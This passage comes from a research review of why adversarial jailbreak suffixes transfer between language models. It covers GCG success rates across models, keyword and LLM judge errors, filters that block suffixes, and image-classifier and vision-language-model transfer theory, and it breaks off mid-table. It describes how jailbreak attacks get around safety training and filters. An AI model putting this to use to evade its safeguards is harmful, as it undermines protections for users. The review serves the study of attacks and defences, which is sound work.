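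Differences in counting this large can make the same underlying rate look like near-total success or near-total failure. Suppose each suffix has a 2% chance of working on any given request to some target, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 200 suffixes on each request will get an answer to about 98% of requests. A researcher who tries three suffixes on each of 25 requests makes only 75 attempts, and has a 22% chance of seeing no success at all. This arithmetic shows that AmpleGCG's 99% does not contradict the zeros that Meade and colleagues found, but it does not explain those zeros, because real suffixes are not independent and the two studies used different targets.

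It would help to know how much success rates vary between suffixes. Ball and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on the suffix's potency as well as on the model and the request, so one suffix per search, or three per source, is a small sample.

AttnGCG, ATLA and the method in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* also transfer more often than plain GCG, according to their developers. Developers have an incentive to tune their own attack well and choose a counting rule that favours it, so results from researchers with a different purpose are a useful check. *Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence, provides such results for a GCG variant designed for transfer, tested on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored each reply, and only a score above 5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates for suffixes found on three undefended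 open models.

| Target | From Qwen2.5-7B (%) | From Llama-3-8B (%) | From Vicuna-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 89 | 38 | 81 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Qwen2-14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B, where Meade and colleagues had found no transfer, now show rates of 4% to 10%. The table does not report rates without a suffix, and the requests are different, so a point or two may be noise. But Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost every benchmark request that Meade and colleagues gave it without a suffix, so a false rate as high as 10% is unlikely. Weak search seems to explain part of the earlier failure.

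But it can't account for most of the variation. The suffixes from Vicuna worked on nearly half of the requests to Yi and on 1% to 3% of the requests to the closed models. The suffixes were the same in each case, so the difference has to come from the targets or from how they relate to Vicuna.

Success on the source model is also a poor guide to transfer. Llama-3-8B was the hardest source to break, with a 38% success rate, but its suffixes had the highest average success on both the open and the closed targets. They even worked more often on Yi than on Llama 3. If both rates cover the same 100 requests, the attacks for at least nine requests must have succeeded on Yi and failed on Llama 3. A test that kept only the suffixes that worked on Llama 3 would have missed those cases. Hofer and colleagues' selection is therefore suitable for testing whether working attacks survive a change of model,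 but it leaves out attacks that work on the target and not on the source.

The two 2026 studies also got different results for transfer within a model family, so a shared family does not guarantee it. Injection strings from Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen3 models, whereas suffixes from Qwen2.5-7B worked on only 3% of requests to a Qwen2 model, a lower rate than on Gemini. The difference could be because the second pair spans two generations of Qwen or because the studies used different tasks.

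### How the judge changes the result

Besides letting gibberish pass, the keyword judge can misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal. The 2023 list of refusal phrases, which Meade and colleagues reprint, includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", as well as "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A reply that gives full instructions and adds that the activity is illegal therefore counts as a refusal. A model that often adds warnings to its answers will look safer than it is when researchers compare targets.

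*Snare* reports an extreme case of the opposite error, in which a keyword judge counts harmless replies as successes. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its text by a genetic algorithm, stops searching when the reply contains no refusal phrase. The researchers ran it against models protected by their defence and asked GPT-4o to assess the replies that AutoDAN had accepted. GPT-4o judged all of these replies harmless on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 96% of them harmless on Vicuna-13B. The defence trains models to give such misleading replies, and the error rates were lower without it.

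A language model can also be unreliable at judging whether an attack succeeded. In the agent study, TAP used GPT-5-mini to rate the agent's first response, and Hofer and colleagues compared its ratings with the results of a program that checked what the agent had done. GPT-5-mini labeled every real success correctly, but it often labeled failed attacks as successes too. Only 52% of the attacks it labeled successful on Qwen3-4B had succeeded, and only 29% of those on GPT-5. Combined with the overall accuracies in the paper, these figures imply that GPT-5-mini's ratings would give a success rate of about 98% on Qwen3-4B, where the true rate was 51%, and 20% on GPT-5, where it was 6%.

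The judge's error is larger in percentage points on Qwen but larger in proportion on GPT-5, because most attacks on GPT-5 fail and the judge can mistake any failure for a success. A small error can then look like transfer, as with Claude 2 in 2023. If a suffix succeeds 60% of the time on its source model and 2% on its target, a judge that wrongly accepts one failure in ten will report 64% and about 12%.

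### What closed systems hide

Meade and colleagues reported their GPT results mainly for consistency with earlier work and drew few conclusions from them. A company may have patched its model against known suffixes without saying so. It may also filter requests and replies, or add a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's message. An outsider sees only the final reply and can't tell which of these produced a refusal.

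Tests on open models show that filters can greatly reduce how often suffixes succeed. In *Snare*, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 71% of requests to Vicuna-13B without a filter. The rate fell to 25% when Llama-Guard screened the requests, to 9% with a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and to zero with WildGuard, another screening model. Vicuna's parameters were the same throughout, but someone with access only through a company's interface could have measured any of the four rates and attributed it to Vicuna's safety training.

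Filters also block some kinds of attack more than others. The perplexity filter left AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna unchanged at 49%, because AutoDAN produces fluent prose. If a closed system used such a filter, readable attacks would appear to transfer better than garbled ones, even if the underlying model were equally vulnerable to both. Testing whether suffixes transfer because models interpret them as instructions therefore requires access to the model without the filter.

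*Snare* defends a model with a small patch. It leaves the original parameters in place and trains under 16 megabytes of additions on data that includes harmful requests. Suffixes found on the three original models tested had a success rate of zero on the patched copies. The paper's measure exaggerates the effect to an unknown degree, because it also counts an attack as a failure if the model gives a harmful answer but the defence can trace the suffix. Even so, outsiders could not see an update of this size to a commercial chatbot, and a suffix that stopped working after it would look like one that had never transferred.

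Researchers can see the system prompts used with open models. Meade and colleagues ran Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat with Llama 2's long system message, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna and Guanaco got a short message asking for helpful and polite answers, and Gemma got none. This difference may help explain why OpenChat resisted the suffixes even though it had not gone through preference optimization for safety. The long message can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes had a zero success rate on Gemma-7B without it, and models that Meade and colleagues had fine-tuned were easy to break even with it. Nobody outside the companies can make even this rough comparison for GPT-4 or Claude.

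Developers also update closed models without renaming them. Liao and Sun measured success rates of 90% on an earlier release of GPT-3.5 and 99% on the next, so an update does not always make a model more resistant. Results for suffixes from Vicuna, however, fell. In 2023 the better of two Vicuna suffixes worked on 34% of requests to GPT-3.5, but in *Snare* suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on 2%. OpenAI may have patched GPT-3.5 in the meantime. The two studies also differ in the version of Vicuna, the search method, the requests and the judge, and any of these could have contributed.

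There is less evidence on newer systems. Neither of the 2026 studies tested a model released that year, and there may be no published measurement of suffix transfer to one. The most recent commercial targets, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The evidence on them comes from tests of injected instructions in agents, which did not measure whether a suffix would make the models answer a harmful request.

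## Theory and experiments from image classifiers

Researchers had seen attacks transfer between image classifiers years before anyone found an adversarial suffix. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and assigns it one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image to which an attacker has added a small change, called a perturbation, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The perturbation is often too small for a person to notice. Other classifiers also mislabel many of these images, including some classifiers with a different architecture or different training images.

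Small classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can control exactly what two of them have in common. In an early account of transfer, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The usual explanations for adversarial examples at the time were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that neither could easily explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason why several highly irregular models should make the same mistake on the same odd input.

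A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring sign. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Moving each of them by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the sum as much as moving a single value of average weight by about 31, which is far outside its range.

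On this view, an attack's success depends more on the direction of the change than on the exact point it reaches. Any direction that points partly along the gradient of the model's loss will work if the step is long enough, so a direction found on one model has a fair chance of working on another. This also helps explain universality, because one direction can raise the loss on many images.

### Gradient alignment

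Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect survives the move to another model. An attack on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label, whereas GCG lowers the loss on a desired reply, but the geometry is the same. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the input, and $g_T$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. Among all small steps of length $\varepsilon$, the one that raises the source's loss most runs straight along the source's gradient:

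$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

For a small step, the change in the target's loss is approximately the inner product of the step with the target's gradient:

$$\Delta\ell_T\approx\delta\cdot g_T=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target could raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g_T\rVert$ by stepping along $g_T$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of that increase that transfers.

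If the two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.2, a transferred step has a fifth of the effect of a direct one. The gradients are 78 degrees apart, but they are much better aligned than two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, which have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. Suppose a direct attack would raise the target's loss by 5, and a rise of 0.8 is enough to change its answer. The transferred step raises the loss by 1, which is enough, while a step in a random direction would typically change it by only about 0.09.

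The formula also allows transfer to be stronger in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same in both directions, but $\lVert g_T\rVert$ depends only on the target, so attacks should transfer better towards the model whose loss is more sensitive to its input. Results from Goodfellow and colleagues fit this prediction. They trained one network normally and another on adversarial examples, which made the second more resistant. Attacks found on the normal network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 40.9% of the time.

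Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained source models on 5,900 images and target models on a different 5,900, without using the targets' outputs to train the sources. The models included linear classifiers and small neural networks. When a source and target had better-aligned gradients, their perturbations were more similar, and an attack made on the source came closer to matching the effect of one made directly on the target. Attacks can therefore transfer between classifiers even when neither was derived from the other or trained to imitate it.

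The experiments also confirmed that the source model's complexity affects transfer, apart from alignment. Attacks from simpler, more strongly regularized models (those whose training penalized complicated solutions) generally transferred better, even when the source models were trained on only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, which in a complicated model has many local peaks that would shift if the model had trained on a different sample of images. An attack can end up on a peak that other models lack. Zou and colleagues suspected something similar when their suffixes' transfer stopped improving late in the search.

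Gradient alignment predicts which attacks will transfer but does not explain why the gradients align. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on a task all come to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and compared its wrong labels with those of two simpler models. When an image fooled both the deep network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When an image fooled both the deep network and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain learned reference points, they gave the same wrong label 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the models' common mistakes, but not all of them.

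Linearity can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that some adversarial examples violate linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many different directions fool a model, and how many of those also fool a second one. They looked for directions at right angles to one another, each of which points partly along the gradient. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each cosine is at least $\alpha$, the number of directions $k$ must therefore satisfy

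$$k\alpha^2\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

At a cosine of 0.2, there can be up to 25 such directions. An attacker who needs only weak alignment therefore has many independent ways to succeed, and a second model would have to resist all of them to be safe.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two simple, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source network, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The misclassified inputs therefore fill a continuous region with many dimensions, and the two networks share a large part of it.

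The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions applies only to those simple networks. For convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the averages were 15 directions on the source network and only 2.2 on the target. The perturbations were also fairly large, with a length of up to 5. A perturbation of length 5, if spread evenly, would change each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 18% of its range.

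An attack's search method also affects transfer. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that looks for perturbations only in the region around an image where the source network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the images, but only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for a plain step along the gradient. As with suffixes, success on the source model was a poor predictor of success on other models.

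Overlapping regions of error suggest that the models' decision boundaries, where one label gives way to another, lie in similar places. Tramèr and colleagues checked this by moving in a straight line away from an image and recording where each model's label changed. Between two neural networks, the boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction, while the source's boundary was 1.64 from the image. A perturbation only slightly longer than the shortest one that fools the source will therefore usually fool the target. More surprisingly, the boundaries were also close in random directions and in directions leading to real images of another class. The gaps were much larger in attacks on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how they had set it up.

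They also proved that the data alone can sometimes guarantee some transfer. Their perturbation needs no source model. To attack a classifier that tells 3s from 7s, they average all the 3s and all the 7s, and push each image along the difference towards the other class. The theorem treats a model as a linear classifier applied to a set of internal features. It requires the classifier's weights to point partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, by a margin much larger than the model's error rate. It also requires that pushing the image moves its features mainly along that difference. If both conditions hold, the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero. This guarantee is modest, but the measured effect was large.

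| Model | Accuracy on normal images (%) | Accuracy on shifted images (%) | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 | No |

A person could still easily recognize the correct digit. Since the attacker used no model, all four classifiers' errors must come from something each of them learned from the data.

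Learning from the same data does not guarantee transfer, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample by adding a code to two pixels at the centre of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. A linear model can't use this code, because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values together, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

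On normal images, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. With the code added, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary gradient attacks fooled only the linear model, and changing signs in the centre fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which two models learn from separate halves of the input. An attack on one half would not affect the model that uses the other half, but an attack on a third model that uses the whole input should work on both. Both cases suggest that training data lead to transfer only to the extent that models learn the same patterns from them. Nobody knows how often competent models can learn such different patterns from real datasets.

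### Non-robust features

To explain the overlap that Tramèr and colleagues measured, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features, the real but easily reversed patterns that Zou and colleagues later cited. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it, so different models may come to rely on the same non-robust features.

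They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

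$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. Suppose cats and dogs differ in two measurable signals. The strong signal is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the faint one is +0.05 and −0.05. Each identifies the animal perfectly, so after scaling each has a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can shift any signal by 0.1, the strong one falls to 0.9 for a cat and remains robustly useful. Scaling multiplies both the faint signal and the attacker's shift by 20, so the scaled signal falls from 1 to −1, the value for a dog. Training only for accuracy does not favor the strong signal.

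To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled. They started with a normally trained classifier and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a new class, perturbed the image until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The perturbations were tiny: if spread evenly, they would change each colour value by less than 1% of its range. A person would still see a dog in an image labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

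The new network did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations were specific to the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The experiment also worked on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with its categories grouped into nine classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images, nine classes (%) |
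|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its numbers are the lowest. When the new class is random, a perturbation can add a small amount of a robust feature, which makes the visible content of an image slightly correlated with its new label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network could learn something from this correlation. With a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs as cats, the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that relied on it would label clean dogs as cats and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% is therefore hard to explain unless the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real images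 of the new class.

Ilyas and colleagues tied this to transfer by repeating the training with five network architectures. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images after training on the fixed-rule images were also, when trained normally, more vulnerable to attacks found on the original classifier. The shared-features account predicts this pattern, because both measurements depend on how readily an architecture learns the features that the original classifier used. But five architectures is a small sample, and some other similarity to the original classifier could explain the correlation.

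Eric Wallace, who had led the 2019 search for triggers on GPT-2, interpreted the relabelling experiment differently. He suggested that the new network was in effect distilling the original classifier, since that classifier had shaped every perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying parameters, because the experiment works across architectures. If it copies the features that the original classifier uses, they said, this is their own hypothesis, because the copied features would not help on clean images unless they were real patterns in the data. The reply is convincing about the images, but it also means that shared features and distillation overlap as explanations, since a student network can acquire its teacher's non-robust features through the teacher's outputs as well as from data they have in common.

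### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features. He trained a classifier $f$ on CIFAR-10, along with ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting values. He then searched for perturbations that would make $f$ choose a wrong class, $y_{\text{targ}}$, while the other ten still gave the correct label $y$. The search minimized

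$$L(f,x,y_{\text{targ}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The second term penalizes any change that misleads the other networks. It should therefore remove patterns that all the networks have learned and leave those that only $f$ has learned. Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that was not used in the search.

| Limit on the perturbation | Method | Success on the source (%) | Success on a new network (%) |
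|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one value | Standard | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| Largest change to any one value | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| Total length | Standard | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Total length | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 |

The perturbations fooled the source network almost every time but rarely fooled another network with the same design and training data. Attacks therefore do not always transfer between models, even when the models are similar.

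Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to shift the labels. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% or 33.2% on clean images, depending on how the size of the perturbations was limited. With his perturbations, the scores fell to 2.5% and 2.8%, well below chance. The networks had learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations, and more than 70% of the time they gave clean images the shifted label.

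He also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Its images are nearly all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was also robust after one pass through the data. But once Nakkiran had trained it until it memorized almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

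In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that fixing bugs will not remove those. They count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. When they added his dataset to their comparison of learning and transfer, it fell on the same trend line.

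Their argument about transfer is the stronger one. Nakkiran searched for adversarial examples that did not affect other networks, and the resulting examples also lacked information useful for classifying clean images. One would expect this if transfer and that information had a common source. A single perturbation can still mix shared features with quirks of the source network, because a standard attack follows the gradient whichever of the two it exploits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, using "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

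Nakkiran's criticism that the definition is vacuous is harder to answer. For any robust feature, he argues, one can invent a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data and differs only on perturbed images, so every dataset would have non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues concede a related weakness, that a robust useful feature combined with a fragile useless one also meets their definition. They answer that the experiment rules this case out, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the relabelled images would then associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The evidence for non-robust features therefore rests more on the experiment than on the formal definition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that evidence too, questioning whether non-robust features are useful in their own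 right.

### Assumptions behind the image results

These theories assume conditions that hold for image classifiers but may not hold for adversarial suffixes. The alignment formula assumes continuous inputs, so that an attacker can take a step of any size in any direction. It also assumes that both models receive the same input values, because otherwise the angle between their gradients has no meaning.

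Some experiments used discrete rather than continuous inputs. Demontis and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from lists of yes-or-no properties, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 42 separate sets of up to ten on-or-off changes that fooled the source model, and 22 of these also fooled the target model. Transfer therefore does not require continuous inputs, although both models in these tests read the same list of properties.

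The theories also need the change to be small. The gradient's predictions hold over a longer distance only if the loss curves very little. The definition of a non-robust feature also depends on how large the allowed perturbations are. In the cats and dogs example, an attacker who could shift signals by more than 1 would reverse the strong signal too, so neither feature would be robust. In the relabelling experiment, the new network's accuracy is evidence of hidden patterns only because the perturbations were too small to turn a dog into a recognizable cat.

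Finally, the models must share a task and its labels. A feature is useful only in relation to a label, and the perturbation based on class averages can't be computed without classes. In all of these transfer experiments, the source and target models learned the same labels from one dataset or from separate samples of it. The results do not show how quickly transfer declines as the models' training data diverge.

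## Tests of the image explanations on language models

Adversarial suffixes violate several assumptions of the image theories. GCG swaps whole tokens, which is too large a step for the alignment formula, so two models with well-aligned gradients could still react differently to the same swap. If the models use different tokenizers, the angle between their gradients is undefined. Transfer is still possible, as it was for the Android-app classifiers, but the formula can't be used to predict how much to expect between language models.

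Suffixes are also visible, and Zou and colleagues point out that text has no counterpart to an image perturbation too faint to notice. They did not consider this a problem, since no text added to a request should make a chat model give a harmful answer, but it complicates any explanation of transfer. The relabelling experiment was evidence of hidden patterns only because its changes were so small. Twenty freely chosen tokens are enough to write a sentence, so when a suffix transfers, the cause might be a hidden pattern or the ordinary meaning of its words.

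The third mismatch is in what the attack changes. An image classifier learns its labels from the whole training set, so any features that two classifiers share are features for the task under attack. A language model first learns to predict text and later learns to refuse, from far fewer examples. Patterns that help it predict web text have no obvious connection to refusal. The shared-features explanation therefore needs a further assumption, such as that pre-training teaches every model which kinds of text precede a cooperative reply and that safety training leaves those associations largely intact.

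Some evidence suggests that models share associations of this kind without any safety training. Some prompts that Jones and colleagues found on GPT-2 led GPT-3 to produce a toxic comment that was worded differently from GPT-2's but had much the same meaning. This doesn't show that the same associations can overcome a refusal.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues try to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input. Two models can compute nearly the same function with very different internal numbers. An attack on the input should then work on both models, while an attack on one model's internal numbers should not work on the other.

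They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and takes a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network stores the same information in a different arrangement, given by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,\qquad \tilde f(x)=\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=f(x)$$

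The two networks give the same output for every input, including those an attacker has altered. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

Suppose two networks each have two internal numbers, but the second network stores them in the opposite order. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second number. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

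A chance match is very unlikely in a realistic number of dimensions. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker uses the strongest $\delta$ of a given length, the fraction of the effect that transfers has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/H$. With $H = 4{,}096$ internal numbers, as in several of the 7B and 8B models Gupta and colleagues tested, the transferred effect has an average magnitude of about 1.2% of the original and goes in the wrong direction half the time.

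The half of the proof about inputs is true by construction, because networks that agree on every input also agree on attacked ones. Real models agree only roughly, and probably less on adversarial suffixes than on ordinary text. Tramèr and colleagues' two-pixel code had already shown that two models can do well on normal data yet be vulnerable to different attacks. The proof therefore explains how an input attack can transfer between models with different internals, but it doesn't predict which input attacks will.

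Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting values. They searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations to the pixels worked about as well on networks left out of the search as on those included, or slightly less well, but perturbations to the activations at an internal layer worked much less often on the left-out networks. Attacks at the earliest layer they tried sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Allowing larger perturbations made the attacks stronger on the networks used in the search but not on the others.

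Gupta and colleagues attacked language models' internal numbers directly, using soft prompts. A model normally starts by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A soft prompt skips the lookup and supplies 80 embeddings that a search has adjusted freely, most of which match no real token. They optimized soft prompts on eight models, mostly from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and tried each one on other models with embeddings of the same length. The soft prompts mostly failed to make the other models' replies more harmful. A text suffix has an advantage in transferring because each model converts it into embeddings using its own table.

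Gupta and colleagues did not run GCG on these eight models, which weakens the comparison with text suffixes. Instead, they cite the 2023 report, which found an increase of about 24% on four closed models. The source, targets and judge all differed from those in the soft-prompt experiment. The eight models might also have resisted one another's text suffixes, as Llama 2 and Gemma resisted suffixes from other models in Meade and colleagues' tests. The results of the soft-prompt search also varied widely between random seeds, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

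They did find an exception among versions of a single model, and it fits their account. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with no loss of success, and the versions' internal representations were nearly identical.

### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

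Gupta and colleagues developed their account to explain a failure to find image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. In many VLMs, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small connector network converts these into a form that a language model can use alongside text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) searched for images that would make such models answer harmful requests. They tested more than 40 VLMs, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

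An image optimized on one VLM always succeeded on that VLM, usually within 500 optimization steps, and it also worked on requests not used in the optimization. It had little or no effect on any other VLM, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the source. Safety training made no difference either. Each image optimized against eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but on no others, and the optimization took about as many steps as it did for one VLM.

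Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between VLMs that began with identical encoders, language models and connectors. An image optimized on one of these VLMs raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on versions trained on additional data, compared with about 87.5% on the source. An image optimized on a VLM after one pass through its training data also had some effect on later versions of the same VLM, but by the third pass the score was only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. An image optimized on eight such closely related VLMs at once transferred strongly to a ninth.

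One close relative resisted every image, including those optimized on all eight others. Its developers first trained the connector alone, then trained it together with the language model. In the other models, the two were trained together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

Gupta and colleagues build on that observation. They argue that text is the real input of these VLMs, and that an image acts more like a direct change to the language model's activations. Each VLM learns its own connector, so an image that produces activations that cause harmful output in one VLM produces different activations in another. This would explain why sharing an encoder or a language model didn't help, and why transfer faded as training continued. When Gupta and colleagues bypassed the connector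 by optimizing its output directly, the attacks did transfer to other VLMs.

However, an image is still an input, so under their own formal definition, two VLMs that computed the same function of images and text would share every image jailbreak. The VLMs evidently compute different functions of adversarial images, even when they answer normal questions about images equally well. Calling images "representation-space" attacks describes where the VLMs diverge, and the experiment on connectors supports that description. But the label does not predict whether two models will treat a new kind of input alike.

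Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that an image gives the search too much freedom. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible values, while their images have about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. The search could therefore always find an image that works on the attacked models and no others, which would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have many options and still transfer. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a fixed amount, there would be about $10^{925}$ possible perturbations.

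Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on similar models. They used GCG to optimize suffixes on pairs of VLMs and tried each suffix on 14 others, without any image. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Transfer appeared stronger when the source and target had the same kind of language model, and the vision encoder made little or no difference. Image jailbreaks, by contrast, had almost never transferred between VLMs from the same collection. The text result is weaker evidence about independently trained models, because several of these VLMs were built from the same language model and, without an image, differ mainly in later fine-tuning. Building a VLM can also weaken the language model's safety training, which would make the targets easier to break with any suffix.

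Gupta and colleagues' results fit the shared-features explanation, since models trained on similar data should compute similar functions. They fit the other explanations equally well, because common ancestry, common safety training, or an ability to read the same instruction would also give two models similar functions.

### What "feature" means for a suffix

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, borrow the argument of Ilyas and colleagues more directly and propose that suffixes are features. Using only harmless examples, they looked for suffixes that make a model answer in a particular style. They had a model rewrite the answers to 1,000 ordinary requests as either poems or numbered points, then searched for one suffix that would make the target model answer in the same style. They tested the suffix on 500 other harmless requests and 520 harmful ones from AdvBench.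 They ran a separate search for each model, and optimized some suffixes as text and others as free embeddings.

| Style and form of suffix | Llama-2-7B: style followed (%) | Llama-2-7B: ASR (%) | Mistral-7B: style followed (%) | Mistral-7B: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, text | 88.4 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
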